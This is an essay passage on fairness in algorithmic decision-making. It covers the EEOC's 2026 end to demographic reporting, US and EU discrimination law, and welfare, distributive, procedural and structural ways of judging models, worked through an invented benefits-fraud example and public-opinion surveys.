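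On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to end the annual reports in which large employers listed their workers by race, sex and job category, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The trade site TrustList says the EEOC also voted that day to rescind the guidelines' selection standards, but NPR's story does not mention that vote, and it still needs confirmation from the EEOC or the *Federal Register*. Such a vote would fit the agency's timetable, since Berkshire Associates' *The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission Publishes Regulatory Agenda* notes that the final rule was due in November.

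### Quotas and missing evidence

Critics of disparate-impact liability argue that it makes employers discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that nearly every job requirement affects some protected group more than another, so almost any employer could face a claim. Validating a test is expensive and may not satisfy a court. Hiring by race until the numbers match is cheaper, and New Haven's decision to discard its exam results is an example of this pressure on employers. The Supreme Court expressed a similar worry in *Wards Cove*, and again in 2015, when it accepted disparate-impact claims about housing but warned that liability based on statistics alone would raise serious constitutional questions.

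Lucas makes a similar argument about workforce reports. She told NPR that after 2020 several companies published their figures and then began to consider race and sex in hiring and promotion, and that some paid managers for meeting diversity targets.

Defenders of the doctrine can answer that the second and third steps exist to prevent this. An employer can keep a test that has a large impact by showing that the test works, or replace it with one that works equally well. Neither requires choosing people by race, and Title VII does not require employers to correct an imbalance by preferring a group. Since 1991 it has also forbidden employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex. That rule seems to prevent an employer from equalising error rates by giving each group its own cut-off, a common technical remedy. The Office's opinion relies on court cases and legal commentary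 and does not estimate how often employers use quotas.

Supporters of collecting group statistics argue that discrimination is hard to prove without them. A rejected applicant seldom knows how the employer treated anyone else. "Erasing data won't erase discrimination. It will make it harder to prove," Kotagal said before the December vote. Olson and Savage (2026) report in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* that the EEOC receives more than 88,000 complaints a year and has used the workforce figures to set priorities and guide some investigations. Karla Gilbride, the agency's general counsel under President Biden, told NPR that these figures let investigators decide quickly which employers to examine.

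Lucas replies that the agency can still subpoena such data during an investigation. But subpoenas only help once investigators already suspect an employer. The loss matters less for AI hiring tools because the reports list a company's employees, not the applicants its software rejected, so nobody could have used them to calculate a tool's selection rates.

A test of intent also works poorly for software. An employer may buy a model without knowing that it disadvantages a group, and the vendor may have trained it without using race. Under *Griggs*, the employer would still have to justify the model. The Office of Legal Counsel would let plaintiffs use statistics as evidence of intent, but in such a case there may have been no intent to discriminate.

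### What remains in force

The June opinion does not have the force of law, as Crowell & Moring point out, and employers can still lose disparate-impact cases under Title VII. Only Congress can repeal the 1991 test, though the courts may narrow it. The EEOC's retreat matters less here than in many other areas of regulation because, according to its regulatory plan, the agency can make binding rules under Title VII only about procedure, record-keeping and reporting (EEOC, 2026). The four-fifths rule was therefore only guidance on what the statute means, and rescinding it does not change the statute. The Labor Department also has its own copy of the guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations.

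Private plaintiffs can continue to sue without the agency. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim, which relies on disparate impact. The Office's opinion expressly does not address age discrimination.

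State law fills some of the gap. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, whatever the intent. California requires private employers with at least 100 workers to report pay and hours by race, sex and job category. Barnes & Thornburg's *EEOC Votes to Scrap 60-Year-Old Workforce Demographic Reporting Requirements* describes this as going significantly beyond the federal reports. New York City's audits also continue, because the city's rules include their own definition of the impact ratio.

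### Case-by-case assessment in the EU

EU law calls this kind of harm indirect discrimination. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, it occurs when an apparently neutral practice would put people of a racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. This necessity test is stricter than the Office of Legal Counsel's standard, which a rational purpose would satisfy.

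A claimant may not need group rates. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had mounted meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, too high for residents to read, and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering. The EU's Court of Justice left the final decision to the Bulgarian court, but indicated that the practice seemed disproportionate and would be indirect discrimination if it was not direct discrimination.

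When claimants do offer statistics, the Court has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), it considered a British law that let employees claim for unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition, a ratio of 0.89. The Court said the difference did not appear to be considerable, but that a smaller gap could also count as evidence of discrimination if it persisted for a long time. The House of Lords later decided that this gap had persisted long enough, but accepted the British government's justification for the law.

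Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell reviewed disparate-impact cases in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021). They found that judges decide case by case whom to compare, how large a gap must be and what evidence to accept, and they concluded that no developer could program these judgements into a system. Because there is no fixed threshold, companies cannot tune a model to barely pass, but they also cannot know in advance what a court will accept. Wachter and colleagues add that courts have often relied on intuition to recognise discrimination, and intuition may fail when an algorithm disadvantages people in ways that nobody notices.

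They therefore propose that companies routinely publish one statistic, conditional demographic disparity, and let judges interpret it. The statistic shows whether a group makes up a larger share of the people rejected than of the people accepted, first overall and then among people who are alike in some relevant respect. The two-department example based on Berkeley's admissions shows how it works.

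| | Women's share of those admitted | Women's share of those rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Both departments | 39% | 58% |
| Less selective department | 21% | 18% |
| More selective department | 83% | 79% |

The overall disadvantage again disappears within each department, so a judge would have to decide whether department is a fair basis for comparison. If the university had steered women away from the less selective department, that discrimination would not show up in each department's figures.

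## Whether to judge AI systems by outcomes or by ethical principles

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, asks whether the courts' use of COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no gap between Black and white defendants. Parity alone is not enough to decide this, and people disagree about which criteria to use. Some consider the effects of decisions on people's welfare, while others consider how benefits and burdens are shared, people's rights, or the relations between groups in society.

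An invented case helps compare these views. A city pays benefits to 10,000 people, half in group A and half in group B. In each group, 500 people are claiming fraudulently. A model flags 500 people in each group, of whom 300 are committing fraud and 200 are honest. The city stops payments to all 1,000 until an investigator reviews their files. In both groups, the selection rate is 10%, the true positive rate and precision are 60%, and the false positive rate is 4.4%. The rates also match in every other group the city compares, so the model passes every parity test while wrongly flagging 400 people.

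### Judging by effects on welfare

Group-fairness metrics count decisions, but the same decision can help one person and harm another. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, illustrate this with screening for type 2 diabetes. Screening takes patients' time and money, and earlier research suggests that it benefits people with a risk above 1.5%. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used survey data on 18,000 US adults to estimate each person's risk from age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity.

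With a cut-off of 1.5% for everyone, doctors would screen 76% of white patients and 93% of Asian patients. To screen 85% of each group, they would have to lower the cut-off to about 1% for white patients and raise it to about 2.5% for Asian patients. Some white patients would then have a test whose drawbacks outweigh its benefits, and some Asian patients would miss one they need. Equalising false negative rates would have much the same effect, since it requires cut-offs of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients. Removing race from the model is no better, because nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a worthwhile test and about 9% of white patients would have a needless one.

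The 1.5% cut-off comes from weighing benefits against costs. Suppose screening gives a benefit *B* to a patient who has the disease and imposes a cost *C* on one who does not. For a patient with risk *p*, it is worthwhile if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

A cut-off of 1.5% therefore implies that finding one case does about 66 times as much good as a needless test does harm. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that applying one well-chosen cut-off to the best available risk estimates maximises a natural measure of welfare for all groups. They allow exceptions when a decision has large effects on other people or on the future. For example, a bank might improve the long-run distribution of wealth by setting different standards for different groups, and a diverse class may benefit every student in it.

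Hu and Chen (2019) prove in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* that, for a common type of model, tightening a parity requirement can reduce the welfare of both groups at once. They measure a group's welfare by how many of its members receive a favourable decision.

Simply adding up welfare gives a rich person's gain the same weight as an equal gain for a poor person. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, use a family of formulas that can favour the worse-off. If *u* is a person's welfare, social welfare is the sum over everyone of

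*u*^(1 − α) / (1 − α)

or of log *u* when α = 1. The number α, which is zero or more, sets how much extra weight the worse-off receive. A small gain for someone at welfare *u* counts in proportion to 1/*u*^α. If one person has four times the welfare of another, a small gain for the poorer person counts the same as one for the richer person at α = 0, four times as much at α = 1 and 16 times as much at α = 2. As α grows without limit, the formula approaches the maximin rule, which considers only the worst-off.

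Suppose a training programme has one place left. It would raise one applicant's welfare from 10 to 16 and another's from 4 to 8.

| α | Increase in social welfare from training the better-off applicant | Increase from training the worse-off applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.038 | 0.125 |

The better-off applicant gets the place at α = 0, and the worse-off applicant gets it at α = 1 or 2.

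Chen and colleagues calculated when statistical parity would be the best policy under this formula, using invented distributions of welfare. In one scenario, where the disadvantaged group gained somewhat less from selection and 60% of all applicants were selected, parity was best at α = 0.83. At α = 1, a common benchmark, the best policy typically selected a larger share of the disadvantaged group than of the other group. But when selection would harm some people, such as borrowers who would later lose their homes, parity could require harmful selections that no value of α would justify.

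To apply the formula to the fraud case, suppose that each of the 400 honest people flagged loses €500 of a €1,000 monthly income through missed work and the cost of borrowing. Each fraudulent claim stopped saves the city €500, and the total savings of €300,000 raise the monthly income of 6,000 taxpayers from €3,000 to €3,050. If income measures welfare and α = 0, the taxpayers' gain of €300,000 exceeds the honest claimants' loss of €200,000. At α = 1, the loss is 400 × ln(1,000/500) = 277 and the gain is 6,000 × ln(3,050/3,000) = 99, so the model does more harm than good. The gain exceeds the loss only when α is below about 0.3.

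In *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, Card and Smith (2020) find that focusing on outcomes provides a powerful basis for criticising fairness metrics, but they list three problems with it: uncertainty, subjectivity and aggregation. Aggregation is especially troubling here because, at α = 0, a gain of €50 each for thousands of comfortable taxpayers justifies halving the income of 400 innocent people. A higher α makes this harm harder to justify, but at any finite α, enough small gains would still outweigh it.

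A defender can reply that almost any public policy harms someone, so the size of the benefits has to matter. The formula can also include values other than total welfare. *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) considers a public defender's office in California that might offer clients free rides to court, because missing a hearing can lead to jail. Vietnamese clients tend to live further from the courthouse than white clients, so their rides cost more. With a budget of $80,000, choosing the rides that prevent the most missed hearings per dollar would mean spending an average of $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues therefore score each policy as

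average value of the outcomes − the sum over groups of λ × |group's average spending − overall average spending|

The office chooses λ. A higher value means it would accept more missed hearings to make spending more equal. In a similar simulation in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, a city that maximised attendance would bring 730 more people to court and give about 30% of the rides to Black residents. Giving them half of the rides would bring in 710 more people, 20 fewer than the maximum. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues say that no single choice is correct.

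### Judging by a principle of distribution

Not all philosophers who care about how welfare is shared want equality. Suppose a city can run a service in three ways, which would give two groups of equal size the following levels of welfare.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Policy 2 | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Policy 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

People who care only about the total prefer policy 1. Strict egalitarians prefer policy 3, even though both groups would be better off under policy 2. Prioritarians believe that a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is, which is the idea behind α. They prefer policy 2 if α is above about 0.4. Sufficientarians want everyone to have enough. If 4 is enough, they reject policy 1 but have no reason to prefer policy 2 to policy 3.

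Weerts and colleagues argue that fairness also depends on people's moral claims to a benefit and on what the benefit would do for them. A job interview, for example, is worth more to someone who is unemployed. Equal error rates therefore do not guarantee equal benefits. A model can also violate equalised odds without harming one group more than the other. Suppose it is equally accurate for two groups, but all its errors are false positives in one and false negatives in the other. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, it harms the two groups equally.

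People also disagree about what gives someone a claim. On a formal view of equality, an applicant's claim to a job depends on the qualifications that person has now. On a substantive view, it also depends on the qualifications the person could have gained without unjust disadvantages. If fewer people in group B are qualified only because of bad schools, the substantive view can support statistical parity, provided that selection benefits everyone selected. The preventive treatment in Weerts and colleagues' earlier example did not meet that condition.

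One objection to principles of distribution is that an evenly shared wrong can satisfy them. In the fraud case, groups A and B bear equal shares of the false accusations, so an egalitarian who compares only these groups has no grounds to object. Such principles can also support levelling down.

Supporters can answer that the city is comparing the wrong people. All 400 people wrongly flagged depend on benefits, while better-off residents who might be cheating on their taxes face no such model. A prioritarian will give the claimants' losses extra weight, and a sufficientarian will ask whether they can still pay for food and rent. On a claims-based view, the 400 honest people were denied money they were owed, whereas the other 600 had no right to the payments they lost. These answers make the principles more plausible, but they require information about income and entitlement that a parity test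 does not use.

### Judging by procedure and rights

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) imagine a US state that replaces its minimum driving age with a model that predicts who will have an accident. Accidents fall at first, but families can no longer plan for when a teenager will be able to drive. Rejected applicants can appeal, but they have little basis for doing so without an explanation of the decision.

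The model is an example of what Wang and colleagues call predictive optimisation, which means using machine learning to predict an individual's future and basing a decision about that person on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, then examined eight systems in detail, including COMPAS and the care-management software. They tested each against seven objections:

- A good prediction may not show which action would help.
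- The target may not measure what matters.
- The people in the training data may differ from those the system is used on.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict, with or without machine learning.
- Technical corrections cannot repair the causes of gaps between groups.
- People cannot effectively challenge the decisions.
- People can change their behaviour to get a better score.

They found at least partial evidence for every objection in every system. For some systems, this evidence came from similar products or from their own analysis, because the developers had published little.

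Wang and colleagues argue that a system must at least deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that its developers promise, and that predictive optimisation systems generally do not. They therefore want developers to show why a system is not harmful before anyone uses it, instead of leaving critics to prove harm afterwards. Their argument is narrower than the claim that such systems are illegitimate whatever their results. In the 2023 draft they call predictive optimisation "presumptively illegitimate", while in the abstract of the version published in 2024 they argue that it fails "on its own terms".

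Narayanan describes the objection that detaining people for crimes they have not yet committed arguably fails to respect them as responsible agents, even if the predictions are accurate, and equally accurate for every race. He does not take a side, but argues that the focus on gaps between groups has drawn attention away from such questions.

Wang and colleagues expect more justification for using a system from governments than from private firms. They also expect more when people cannot go elsewhere, when the consequences are severe, or when the decision imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity. The fraud model meets all four conditions. If it is used to detect past fraud, it is not predictive optimisation, but the objection about challenging decisions still applies. Wang and colleagues cite the Dutch welfare scandal, in which an automated system contributed to false fraud accusations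 against 30,000 parents and the government eventually resigned. In the invented city, 400 honest people lose their income before anyone hears their side. They would have a complaint about this even if taxpayers benefited much more.

However, insisting on good procedure can cause serious harm. Narayanan cites a 2018 simulation in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found that using predictions to decide whom to jail before trial could reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. If so, a court that rejects such software on principle may keep people in jail who could safely go home.

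Wang and colleagues can answer that there are alternatives to both complex software and unaided judges. Simple scoring formulas that people can calculate by hand are often about as accurate as machine learning, and are easier to explain and challenge. A court could also help defendants attend their hearings instead of jailing those who seem likely to miss them. For scarce opportunities, such as college places, Wang and colleagues suggest a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. They accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including having no system, would cause other serious harms, so their position still involves judging outcomes.

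### Judging by social structure and relations

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2021) objects that fairness metrics examine a decision in isolation from the society around it. Suppose a college judges all applicants accurately by the same academic standard. This satisfies formal equality, but if Black children have worse schools, the college will pass that disadvantage on. Green instead starts from substantive equality, which aims to remove social hierarchies that let some groups dominate others.

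Green recommends reducing inequality before a decision and reducing the harm to people who are judged unfavourably. Unequal base rates cause the conflict between fairness criteria, so improving the conditions behind them would reduce that conflict. Unequal error rates would also do less damage if a high-risk score led to help instead of jail.

Fish and Stark (2022), in *It’s Not Fairness, and It’s Not Fair*, focus on relational equality, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's idea that equality concerns whether people can deal with each other as equals, rather than only how much each person gets. In their model of a job market, a firm offers a candidate low wages because it believes that other firms will treat the candidate badly too. The firm has no prejudice against the candidate, who is at least as skilled as people who get better offers. The firm's belief may be false, and can remain so,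 because the type of equilibrium they study requires players to be right only about moves that actually occur, not about what would happen if someone acted differently. Fish and Stark show that statistical parity, equalised odds, individual fairness and counterfactual fairness do not rule out this outcome.

Narayanan gives a real example of unequal treatment that an audit of one system would miss. Employers use automated video interviews and personality games mainly to screen people for low-paid work, such as jobs in shops and call centres, and rarely to hire the psychologists and software engineers who build these tools. Even if a tool treats men and women or Black and white applicants equally, people looking for low-paid work still bear the indignity of performing for a machine. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (2022), which Jain and colleagues cite, also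 approaches algorithmic fairness through structural injustice, drawing on feminist political philosophy.

In the fraud case, this view leads to questions about why the city watches benefit claimants so closely and why those who are flagged lose their income. Perhaps the rules are so complicated that honest people's claims look suspicious.

Officials may reply to structural criticism that they cannot reform society before deciding what to do about a model. Wang and colleagues leave it out of their argument because it often fails to persuade the people in charge of a system. Narayanan adds that structural critics have engaged less with technical details, so they tend to ask only blunt questions, such as whether a system should exist.

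But officials could make some structural changes themselves, such as simplifying the city's forms and continuing to pay people during an investigation. Fish and Stark also show that one can precisely define at least the most blatant relational unfairness, although they accept that mathematics alone cannot achieve relational equality. They add that nobody has to accept the whole theory to see that the underpaid candidate in their example is treated unfairly.

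### Agreement and the choice of values

All four approaches give the city reasons to continue payments until an investigator confirms fraud. Honest claimants would keep their income, which improves welfare and protects people who have little. They would also get a chance to respond before losing anything, and officials would no longer have the power to leave them without money because of a flag. The main drawback is that the city would pay some fraudulent claims for longer, but this drawback is small if investigations are quick.

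The approaches reach different verdicts when the facts change. Suppose a new model flags 1,000 people, only ten of whom are honest, but nobody can explain why it flags anyone. Someone who judges by welfare may accept the model because it makes so few mistakes. Someone who judges by rights may reject it because the ten honest people cannot effectively defend themselves. If the city then learns to explain every flag, a structural critic may still object that the city investigates poor people much more closely than rich ones.

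Judging by outcomes does not avoid these moral disagreements. The earlier calculation included the €300,000 that taxpayers gained but left out the same amount that the 600 fraudulent claimants lost. If the city counts both, they cancel out at α = 0 and only the honest claimants' loss of €200,000 remains, so the model reduces total welfare instead of increasing it. No measurement can determine whether losing money one had no right to should count as a harm. The city also has to choose α and decide how to value things that have no price, such as the fear of being accused.

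A developer who never mentions values still makes choices about them. Hu and Chen prove that for any set of decisions an ordinary model makes, there is a set of weights on people's welfare that would lead a social planner to make the same decisions. For a benefit that can be divided, such as hours of support, a person's weight is inversely proportional to how much they would gain from a little more. If two people get the same number of hours but one would gain twice as much from an extra hour, the allocation implicitly gives that person's welfare half the weight. Others can use these weights to ask whether the result is defensible, though not to infer what the developer intended.

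Narayanan thinks choosing values in advance is difficult in practice. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that officials usually discover what they value by comparing particular policies. Most people cannot say how much freedom they would trade for safety in general, but they may be able to choose between two bail policies. Software usually needs an explicit goal before anyone has compared such policies. In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest showing policymakers a series of comparisons and finding the λ that best matches their answers.

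In 2016, white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in areas where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas based on efficiency and cost. Narayanan considers the result unjust because it perpetuates old inequalities, but argues that the public has to decide how far a company must go to correct them. In Narayanan's view, a fairness formula that most people reject will meet fierce resistance, however good the philosophical case for it.

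### What people say they would accept

Surveys can show which trade-offs people prefer. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked 136 Americans, matched to the population by sex, age and ethnicity, how a court in a hypothetical city should allocate free rides. Half of the city's residents were Black and half were white, but Black residents lived further from the courthouse. Most respondents were willing to let more people miss court, and so risk jail, to give more rides to Black residents. On average, both Democrats and Republicans wanted Black residents to get about half of the rides, but opinions varied widely within each party. The sample was small, and the poll did not seek out people facing trial.

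Narayanan reports that Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people whether they would rather be the victim of certain crimes or spend various lengths of time in jail. The respondents' answers implied that even short periods in jail are so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention. Stevenson and Mayson concluded in 2022 that no existing risk-assessment tool could identify people who posed such a risk. If so, courts should not use these tools to detain anyone, even if the tools have equal error rates. However, the answers depend on how well people can imagine being in jail or being the victim of a crime, and other methods might give different results.

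People who receive benefits are closer to the fraud case. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes three surveys of more than 3,200 people in the US and the UK, led by the psychologist Mengchen Dong. Participants chose between a human official who would take longer to decide on a benefit claim (eight weeks, for example) and an AI system that would decide faster but with a 5–30% higher risk of wrongly refusing it. About 20% of the US sample, which was representative of the population, were receiving benefits. The UK survey aimed for equal numbers of recipients and non-recipients of Universal Credit, a benefit for low-income households.

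Many people would accept slightly less accuracy in return for a faster decision, but benefit recipients were significantly more likely than non-recipients to reject the AI system. Non-recipients also overestimated how much recipients would trust it, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Recipients understood non-recipients' views better.

A government that relied on average opinion could therefore misjudge what the people affected want. Suppose 60% of non-recipients and 30% of recipients would accept an AI system that decides recipients' claims. If recipients are 20% of the population, 54% of the public would accept the system, but 70% of recipients would not.

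The researchers also told some UK participants that they could appeal to a human official. This increased trust only slightly, and many participants preferred human officials even if the AI system was just as fast and accurate. A right of appeal may still protect people who do not trust the system by correcting mistakes, but a government cannot assume that it will make claimants willing to accept decisions by AI.
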